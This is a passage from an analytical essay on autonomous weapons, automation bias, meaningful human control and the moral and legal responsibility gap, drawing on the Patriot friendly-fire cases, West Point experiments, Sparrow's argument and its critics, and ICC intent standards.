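Three groups of people therefore had a chance to notice the mistake, but the Belgrade bombing showed that extra checks help only if they draw on separate information. Suppose each group misreads one friendly aircraft in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about once in a thousand. If they all rely on the same faulty track, all three can be wrong one time in ten, and the extra people add nothing. The published findings do not show which case is closer to what happened. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported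 that soldiers had violated launch procedures and that the public summary did not explain the violations or why the batteries had misidentified the jet. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed.

The army could still call Patriot a success because its history of the war, as the Arms Control Association reported, credited the system with destroying all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged. If Patriot engaged only those nine missiles and the two jets, about 18% of its targets were friendly. A count of successful interceptions doesn't show this because it measures whether Patriot hit its targets, not whether it should have fired at them.

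### Air defence as a precedent

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) summarises a wider study that Bode wrote with Tom Watts. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and analysed well-known failures, including the shooting down of an airliner over Iran in January 2020. They argue that decades of developing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations. Each faster radar or more automated display left operators a little less to do, and this came to seem normal without any government having to decide that operators should matter less.

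The argument matters beyond air defence because diplomats often treat air-defence systems as the acceptable kind of autonomy. *Meaning-less human control*, an article about the study of the same name, cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. If governments take current practice as their standard, a crew in the same position as the one that shot down the Tornado could satisfy a treaty requiring "human control".

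The study is better evidence of how control can erode than of how often it does, because it draws on well-known failures, where the operators did not prevent a disaster. An operator who correctly holds fire seldom makes the news, so a collection of accidents cannot show what proportion of machine errors people catch.

People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The paper calls this error algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. A rule telling operators to distrust their computers would reduce automation bias but encourage algorithm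 aversion.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Experiments can isolate the effect of the advice, which is not possible in accidents where other things also went wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in pictures as their own side's or the enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI system or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

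The main result is that the estimated chance of people changing their answer after AI advice varied with their background in AI. It was 20% among those with the least background, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

However, this measures how often people switched, whether or not they were right to do so. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would produce 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to advice, so a switch may be sensible even if it leads to a wrong answer.

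Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the risk of switching when it was wrong was roughly double these figures. They estimate that risk at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

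They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. Yet their totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they counted all of those rounds, many of the "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The cadets' lower rate of harmful switching does not depend on this figure.

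The cadets' results are encouraging for anyone who wants humans to approve attacks, but they do not prove that military training caused the difference, because people were not assigned to West Point at random and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The cadets also took a short voluntary survey for a tiny amount of course credit, whereas a real operator may watch a screen for hours while the machine is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones, so the experiment may understate automation bias among operators of reliable weapons.

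It also leaves out the difficulty the Patriot crew faced. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden and participants could not check the advice. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds because they wanted to know whether people use the evidence they have. Training can help people do so, but it cannot help much if a crew has no evidence of its own.

### Approving a list of names

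Lavender is software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza to search large databases for suspected combatants. People order the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it may be an example of what Wood warned about, in which an officer approves each strike but leaves the decision to the software. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported in 2024 that some officers had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

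Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of approval within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, humans had more control than the first reports suggested, but much of it lay with whoever chose the confidence threshold. A lower threshold puts more people on the list, including more by mistake, before any officer reviews their files.

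The number of names officers rejected, their reasons, and how often they were right would be better evidence of their control than the number of seconds they spent on each name, even if both sides agreed on that number. An officer could spend an hour on a file and add nothing if everything in it came from the software. But an officer who happened to know that the man had died a month earlier might need only twenty seconds to stop a strike.

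The American Maven Smart System raises similar questions on a larger scale. Kahn and colleagues report that it allowed 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps to match the performance of a targeting operation that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Much of the work it replaced was probably routine, but some of those 2,000 people would have noticed when a report looked odd. An army that removes them needs another way to catch such errors.

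### Measuring the human contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for how much a person contributes. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero. If *p* is the probability of each possible outcome, the entropy is:

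*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

Let *Z* be whether the weapon strikes and *Y* be the machine's classification of the object. The human share is the uncertainty that remains about the strike once the machine's classification is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the strike:

*human share = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)*

The human share ranges from zero, when the operator always follows the machine and its output predicts every strike, to 100%, when the operator's decisions have no connection to that output.

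Suppose that the machine recommends a strike half the time, and the operator departs from its advice in 5% of cases, equally often in each direction. Strikes and non-strikes are then equally likely, so the total uncertainty is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

*−(0.05 × log₂ 0.05) − (0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits*

The human share is therefore about 29%. Other rates of departure give:

| How often the operator departs from the advice | Human share |
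|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

In the last row, an operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends changes every outcome but scores zero, because the machine's output still predicts what will happen. The measure captures how much the operator adds that nobody could have predicted from the machine's output.

This measure does not capture good judgement. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, equally often in each direction, an operator who spots and corrects every error scores 29%, and all the decisions are right. An operator who reverses the machine's advice whenever she rolls a 1 on a twenty-sided die also scores 29%, but she reverses mostly correct advice and lowers the share of right decisions from the machine's 95% to 90.5%.

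Douer and Meyer used the model to study a simplified weapon that classifies objects for an operator who has the final say. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has separate information. The human share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects, and rises as the human gets better at it. The share is below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, and close to zero when the machine's sensitivity is more than three times the human's. The share is higher if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are, because the operator then has a reason to ignore some of the machine's advice.

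Douer and Meyer therefore argue that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The Tornado case supports them, since the crew had even less to contribute than the model's operator, who at least has separate information. But a low score does not always mean that the person is useless. If a machine is wrong once in a thousand decisions and an operator catches every error, her share in the example above is only about 1%, even though she is a perfect fail-safe and saves lives.

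The model also doesn't account for time. It gives the same score to an operator who must approve a strike and one who can only veto it, as long as they reach the same decisions. But if the operator doesn't respond in time, a strike that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that can only be vetoed goes ahead.

### What testers can know

People who work on a weapon before deployment have more time to think than operators but know less about the circumstances of its use. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends settling as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. This works only if what people learned in advance is still true when the weapon is used.

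The Tornado case shows how quickly the result of a pre-flight check can stop being true. Before the engines started, ground crew checked the aircraft's encrypted identification equipment and confirmed that it worked. The board later found no firm evidence that it had answered any queries during the mission. The check had covered the equipment only on the ground. The senior commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's replies again after take-off.

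Software that learns from examples can also do worse on new data that closely resemble its test data. In 2019, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, though newer models may be more robust. The better classifiers generally stayed ahead of the worse ones, so the original test was still useful for choosing between them, but it was much less reliable for predicting how many errors they would make. A battlefield will usually differ from a test range more than these two sets of photographs differed from each other, and the enemy has a reason to increase the difference.

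Rare errors are hard to rule out even under unchanging conditions. If testers observe no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To show that an air-defence system misidentifies fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 passes without a mistake. Testers can simulate many of these passes, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is. A simulation of Patriot that left out silent power failures in friendly jets would have missed the combination of events that killed the Tornado's crew.

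A software update requires new tests, and it can also make what operators have learned about the system out of date. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate update can make a human and an AI system perform worse together if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust the old version. A unit might therefore make worse decisions after an update until its operators learn the new weaknesses, and testing the software alone would not reveal this problem.

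In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff by about half. The office is independent of the programmes that develop weapons, and it oversees tests of whether they work in realistic conditions with ordinary crews. The cut weakens governments' common argument that rigorous testing can compensate for less human control at the moment of use, because fewer independent testers are available to check whether it does. The armed services still run their own tests, and the cut does not show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

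Testers also influence how operators behave. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% from one described as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI system or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, and it might be for a real weapon, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A certificate can make operators trust a weapon more without making it more accurate where they use it.

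### Blame at the console

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human, such as an operator, takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver is formally in charge but has had no time to understand the situation.

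Investigators do not always focus only on the operators. The British inquiry into the Tornado went beyond the crew who fired to examine software, training, communications, route planning and the aircraft's own equipment. The public findings on the Navy jet look more like Elish's description, because they mentioned the soldiers' breach of procedure but included little about anyone else and did not explain why the system had shown the soldiers a missile. The full investigation may have gone further.

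Douer and Meyer hope that their measure could protect operators by showing how little they contributed. It could help, provided nobody treats a low score as an excuse. An operator who approves every strike without looking at the screen also scores zero, and she may deserve blame for not looking, though whether a court could convict her is a separate question. Investigators would have to ask whether the score was low because the operator did not bother to check the advice or because the people who designed her job had given her no way to.

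### What armies would have to measure

The evidence is strongest against treating human approval as enough by itself. The Patriot crew approved their attack, and so did everyone who mistook the Navy jet for a missile. Operators may still be useful, since the West Point results suggest that people with suitable training resist bad advice fairly well when they can check it. Supporters of attack-level control therefore need to require a separate source of information and enough time to use it, as the more careful ones already do.

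Designers and testers affect what a weapon does, but the claim that they control it needs a similar condition. The people who wrote Patriot's criteria could control its behaviour over Kuwait only if somebody told them about conditions there or adapted their work when the system arrived. This is further evidence against a lifecycle view that only lists stages.

Armies could measure how much control crews still have over a particular weapon by testing them on recommendations already known to be right or wrong. Running the test with and without a second source of information would show whether the results depend on the crews or on the information they have. Repeating it after each software update would show how long earlier results remain valid.

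Records from real operations would be even more valuable. For each recommendation, an army would need to know what the operator saw, what she decided, how long she took and what the object turned out to be. The most informative records would be of near misses, in which a crew saw a hostile symbol and correctly held fire. The inquiries' public findings don't include how often Patriot crews did this in 2003. If they did it dozens of times, the two shootdowns were failures of a human check that usually worked, but if they never did, the check may not have existed.

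## Whether anyone is morally responsible when many people decided

The Tornado case leaves it unclear whether anyone had enough control over the airmen's deaths. If nobody did, perhaps nobody deserves blame for them. Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a version of it about weapons. Their critics disagree about what is wrong with the argument.

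### Machines that keep learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and the operating manual hands control to the user. A man who burns down his house with a sound candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that machines which learn during use upset this arrangement:

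1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules in response to experiences that its maker and operator cannot fully predict or check.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, neither of them has enough control.
4. So some of its actions leave nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.

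One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this delay. The delay is not a defect either, because the system learns by making errors. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap.

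In a footnote he rejects the reply that makers can predict errors statistically, on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. He rejects it too quickly. A commander who knows that a munition mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for missile launchers knows a lot about the risk she is taking, even though she can't rule out a particular error.

His argument applies best to a weapon that keeps learning in the field. An army can prevent this by freezing the software before deployment, and testers can then measure its error rate. But the frozen software may still be too opaque for anyone to predict which truck it will misidentify.

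### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to charge instead. One can set out his argument in five premises, the last of which Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, makes explicit:

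1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. We cannot fairly hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible for it.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.

It follows that using such weapons in war is unethical. Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect. He thinks that we treat enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody can answer for the decision to kill them, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that blameless accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

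He argues that the programmers aren't responsible. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the more it can make choices the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies normally hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its targets, the commander's orders influence its choice without determining it, and she might be punished for a decision she did not control.

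Sparrow thinks we can blame a machine only if we can punish it, and we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that would move us. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would put a person at risk, which the army had built robots to avoid. He expects future weapons to resemble child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

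Sparrow means much more by "autonomous" than the ICRC or the US Department of Defense does. He has in mind machines with something like beliefs, desires and values, which they revise through experience. He says existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons and raise no new problem of responsibility. His argument therefore does not cover a munition that compares heat signatures with a target profile, although campaigners often apply it to such weapons. Those campaigners need another reason to think that nobody is responsible, such as the opacity of the software or the number of people involved.

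### Sharing blame within the hierarchy

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects the premises used to clear the programmers and the commander of blame. The best argument for his view is that Sparrow asks whether each candidate could fairly carry the whole blame alone, but armies do not have to choose one person. Superiors at each level limit what their subordinates may do, and several of them can be partly at fault for the same killing. If the weapon operates within this hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. The commander then answers only for her own part, which removes much of the unfairness that troubles Sparrow.

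However, in an ordinary hierarchy the soldier who fires also answers for his part. If a commander gives careful orders and a well-trained soldier deliberately shoots a prisoner, most of the blame is the soldier's. If a machine shoots the prisoner instead, it is not obvious who bears the soldier's share of the blame, and the commander has been just as careful. The commander does owe more care when using a machine, as Schulzke could reply, because a machine cannot restrain itself as an adult soldier can. But she might meet that higher standard and the machine might still kill the prisoner.

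### Robillard's choice

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks the responsibility gap rests on a confusion. In his view, if a weapon is a genuine agent, able to respond to moral reasons, it is responsible for its own decisions. It also has rights or interests, so even reprogramming it might be wrong. If it is not an agent, the people who designed and used it are responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. His journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them.

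Robillard is convinced that no machine will ever be an agent, so in practice he too rejects the premises about programmers and commanders. He compares a weapon to a social institution, and he thinks a set of decision procedures has the same moral standing whether software or office workers carry it out.

Robillard's claim that a weapon must be either an agent or a tool works well for today's munitions. It is less convincing for Sparrow's future machines, because child soldiers seem to be the intermediate case that Robillard calls incoherent.

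He also leaves more room for blameless deaths than he suggests. In his 2025 essay, he claims that responsibility falls back on the organisations that create and use the weapons "with no moral remainder left over", but he also allows for genuine accidents for which nobody is responsible. He suggests borrowing strict liability from the law on harmful drugs, which makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault and so doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. He also concedes that collective action has blind spots, so the result may not be what any contributor intended. A reader commented on the 2017 essay that this leaves "an epistemic and practical responsibility gap", because the line of contributors may be too stretched out for anyone to know whom to assess.

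Robillard's most useful point is that talk of responsibility gaps may lead designers to believe that nobody can be responsible for a weapon, and so to stop asking whether they are at fault. This is a good reason to investigate before declaring a gap, but it does not prove that no gaps exist.

### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenges the premise about the commander more directly. On his definition, she controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if she gave it and would not happen if she didn't. If she orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound, she controls that bombing. If she orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control which targets it hits, because it might easily have hit others or none. But she does control whether the people there face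 the risk of being hit.

Himmelreich identifies three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander does not control the attack on these particular soldiers.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the attack on these particular soldiers.

Some philosophers use a weaker notion of control and say that she has it. Others say that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control, either because moral luck is real or because the outcome resulted from something they did control. Himmelreich instead gives up the claim that she is responsible for this particular attack and holds that she is responsible for taking the risk.

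Himmelreich compares her to a killer who has two captives and operates a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot choose which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. In Himmelreich's other example, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader may not deserve blame, but she has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise.

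The rescue is the better comparison because the killer was certain to kill someone, but it also shows how limited the reply is. Himmelreich mainly establishes that the commander must answer for her decision, which is less than Sparrow wanted for soldiers killed while surrendering. In the patrol case, the outcome she controls is whether the weapon attacks any target at all, which is close to saying that she controls whether to launch it. Wood (2024), whose argument for limits set before launch relies on the same decision, goes further and thinks that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the deployment and everything that follows from it.

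### Ministries and companies as wrongdoers

Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, accepts that sometimes no individual can bear the responsibility. But he assigns responsibility to group agents within the military-industrial complex, such as a state or a weapons company, and to the complex as a whole.

The strongest argument for treating a group as an agent comes from a voting puzzle. Suppose three officials vote on whether to approve a munition, and approval requires both reliable software and well-trained crews.

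| | Is the software reliable? | Are the crews well trained? | Should the munition enter service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the ministry counts votes on each requirement, it approves the munition, even though two of the three officials would have rejected it. Each official may have judged the evidence carefully. The philosopher Philip Pettit has used puzzles like this to argue that a group can be responsible for a decision in a way that its members are not.

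But a ministry cannot suffer, so it fails Sparrow's test for punishment just as a machine does. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* rejects the premise that machines cannot be punished. Anyone who relaxes the test only for ministries must explain why it should still exclude robots. A reasonable answer is that people run a ministry, and they can apologise for it, pay the victims' families and change its voting rule.

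Taylor claims only that group responsibility may close the gap or reduce its harmful effects. *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025), a policy note for the same Dutch-backed commission as Assaad and Hepworth's, also concerns collective responsibility. Miller has generally understood this as responsibility that individuals hold jointly, which avoids blaming an institution that feels nothing. But it requires that the individuals have done something for which they can be held responsible.

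### Accepting blame in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard propose that someone should accept responsibility before a weapon's launch. They call this a "moral gambit" because nobody can fully predict what the weapon will do. The person hopes nothing unforeseen will happen but accepts that it might. She must also accept any later blame as a judgement of her character, not as a formality.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call a similar idea "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act in a war, and suggest that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to do so. Both proposals reject the premise that it is unfair to hold a commander responsible for a weapon she did not control, on the grounds that she has consented to be held responsible.

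Consent removes some of the unfairness, provided she can refuse without ruining her career. But accepting blame is different from deserving it. A man who agrees to go to prison for his brother's crime takes on the punishment without becoming guilty. A gambit can still clearly create a duty to explain, apologise, resign or pay compensation.

Personal responsibility may do the most good before the launch, because an officer who will have to answer for a farmer's death has a strong reason to ask how often the software mistakes farm trucks for launchers. A minister who signs for ten thousand launches at once has much less reason to ask about any of them.

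### Four acceptable risks and one death

Sparrow considers only the programmers, the commander and the machine. The lifecycle conception adds testers, buyers, instructors and intelligence officers, each of whom may have known something important and had a chance to act on it. It gives a good answer to his claim that nobody is to blame. But dividing the decisions among more people makes it more likely that each of them behaved acceptably. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome when many people each contributed a little to it.

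In the hypothetical strike, a munition searched for missile launchers among other vehicles. Suppose planners expect one wrong strike in every ten missions and accept that risk. Four people then each raise that risk by half without breaking the rules of their own jobs.

| Who raises the risk | How | Wrong strikes expected per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | The planners' estimate | 0.10 |
| An engineer at the supplier | She releases an update that makes errors half as frequent again | 0.15 |
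| A tester | She approves the munition for terrain where errors are half as frequent again | 0.23 |
| An intelligence officer | She underestimates traffic, so there are half as many civilian vehicles again as she reports | 0.34 |
| The commander | She enlarges the area, which brings in half as many civilian vehicles again | 0.51 |

The munition destroys a farm truck and kills its driver. The planners would not have approved a rate of one wrong strike in every two missions, but nobody asked them to approve that rate. The four contributors did not know about one another's decisions, so nobody understood what the munition was likely to do, and the tracing condition also fails.

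Blame also can't be divided according to how much each person could have reduced the risk. If any one of the four had held back, the risk would have been a third lower. Each of them therefore accounts for a third of the risk on this measure, and the four shares add up to more than the whole.

Each of them is nevertheless responsible for creating a risk, and would be even if the driver had stayed at home that day. Each should be able to explain why the risk seemed reasonable. Any responsibility for the death arises only because the driver died, and his family can demand that someone answer for it. Himmelreich would say that the contributors are responsible for the risks they created and for nothing further. Someone who believes in moral luck would say that all four also bear some responsibility for the death. The death does not show, on either view, that any of them was at fault.

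Himmelreich also argues that commanders can foresee mistakes, because no weapon is perfect. This commander could foresee about one wrong strike in seven missions. The actual risk was more than three times higher, and that difference affects how much blame she deserves.

The word "acceptable" is suspect, though, because a risk may be acceptable only if others are not adding to it. The engineer should have told the army that its error rate was out of date, and somebody should have had the job of combining the figures. An official who had that job and neglected it is to blame. If nobody had it, the fault lies with whoever organised the process or, as Taylor would say, with the ministry itself. Many apparent gaps in responsibility probably involve a neglected duty of this kind. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse after the first such death, because everyone then knows how the risks can build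 up.

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that when decisions are divided among developers, operators and the machine, no single actor can definitively be held responsible. That may be true, but several people can share responsibility, as four bank robbers do. Unlike the robbers, however, the developers and operators intended nothing wrong. The harder task is to find out who knew what, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that this becomes more difficult as systems become more complex.

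### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Giulio Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. In a culpability gap, there is nobody it would be fair to blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot understand or explain what they did through the machine. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from the institutions that used the machine. An active responsibility gap exists beforehand, when people are not aware enough of their duties, or not able or motivated enough to carry them out.

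The conceptions of autonomy and control differ in which of these they help with.

| Gap | Spectrum conception | Lifecycle conception | Attack-level control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Identifies the last person who could have stopped the strike | Finds earlier fault, if there was any | Can close it if the person had enough time and information |
| Moral accountability | Helps little | Helps if designers and instructors make the weapon understandable | Can close it if the person judged the target for herself |
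| Public accountability | Helps describe the human's role | Can close it if institutions keep and disclose records | Helps little unless the person records her reasons |
| Active responsibility | Helps little | Can close it by giving people duties at every stage | Covers only the person who decides on the attack |

Attack-level control handles culpability better than the lifecycle conception does because it puts one person in a position to know about the target and refuse. It loses that advantage if she has no more information than the Patriot crew had. The lifecycle conception handles public accountability and active responsibility better, since the number of people involved is less of a problem there. Several people can each have a duty to prevent the same death, and an institution can explain a strike without finding a culprit.

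Closing one gap can therefore leave another open. With complete records, the army could tell the driver's family exactly how four permitted decisions led to his death, but the family would still have nobody to blame. A general who had signed a blank cheque might accept the blame but be unable to explain to them what had happened.

### What further evidence could settle

Some of the remaining disagreement is factual. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, Bo (2025) disputes the claims that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people and that mistakes in targeting will always leave gaps in accountability. If investigators usually found that someone had been careless, culpability gaps would be rare on almost any theory. Published inquiries are too few and too selective to show how often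 this happens.

The larger dispute is about the conditions for blame. Himmelreich and Sparrow could agree on every detail of a strike and still disagree about whether control over the risk was enough for blame. More test data would not settle whether a ministry can be a wrongdoer, or whether an officer can take on blame by consenting to it.

Scholars also disagree about how much it matters if nobody is to blame. Robillard considers a genuine accident with an autonomous weapon no more troubling than one with any other equipment. Matthias points out that society already bears the cost of some blameless accidents, through taxes and insurance. Sparrow, by contrast, thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

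*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, raises a difficulty for this last position. A commander may refuse a more precise AI system because it is less proven, and rely instead on people who are slower or worse at telling civilians from combatants. Refusing the system does not free her from blame, because she accepts deaths she could have foreseen and avoided.

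Suppose that an autonomous weapon would kill five civilians with nobody to blame, while human crews would kill twenty through carelessness. Sparrow's condition seems to favour the human crews. Having someone to blame hardly seems to justify fifteen more deaths, so the condition is probably too strict as an absolute rule. But blame also gives people a reason to be careful. The weapon might kill more than five civilians if its developers and commanders knew that nobody would have to answer for its mistakes.

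## Whom the law can hold to account

People can deserve blame for a strike even if they broke no law that a court could punish them under. Each legal route to accountability has its own conditions, and a strike that meets none of them leaves a gap. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives a test case in which a weapon meant to attack a tank instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Suppose the weapon is a munition that a commander launched over a road where she expected enemy armour.

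### What the commander knew

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created it. To convict the commander of attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to prove that she "intentionally" directed the attack against them. Article 30 sets the general rule that a crime requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

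A commander who sets a munition to attack buses is guilty. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats the case as equally clear if she was practically certain that the munition would hit civilians. The dispute is about a commander who saw only a risk of hitting them. Recklessness means foreseeing that harm may follow and taking the risk without justification. Civil-law countries have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing the harm and accepting that it may happen.

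Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if this causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both took "wilfully" to include recklessness. The ICC has applied a stricter test of intent. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the court's Katanga case to argue that Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, cite the Lubanga judgment of 2012 for the same point.

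| What the commander thought | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the munition to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| She was practically certain that it would | Guilty | Guilty |
| She saw the risk and accepted it | Guilty, on the tribunal's reading | Disputed, but probably not guilty |
| She should have seen the risk but did not | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The third row is still open because Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", and the definition of the crime of attacking civilians uses its own term, "intentionally". Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines what state of mind that crime requires when people fight with semi-autonomous weapons or choose targets with AI support. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she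 concludes that even *dolus eventualis* would often be too demanding a standard for a conviction, because working with a machine changes what people perceive. An officer who trusts the display may never notice the risk, and so cannot have accepted it. Automation bias can therefore weaken both the officer's control and the case against her.

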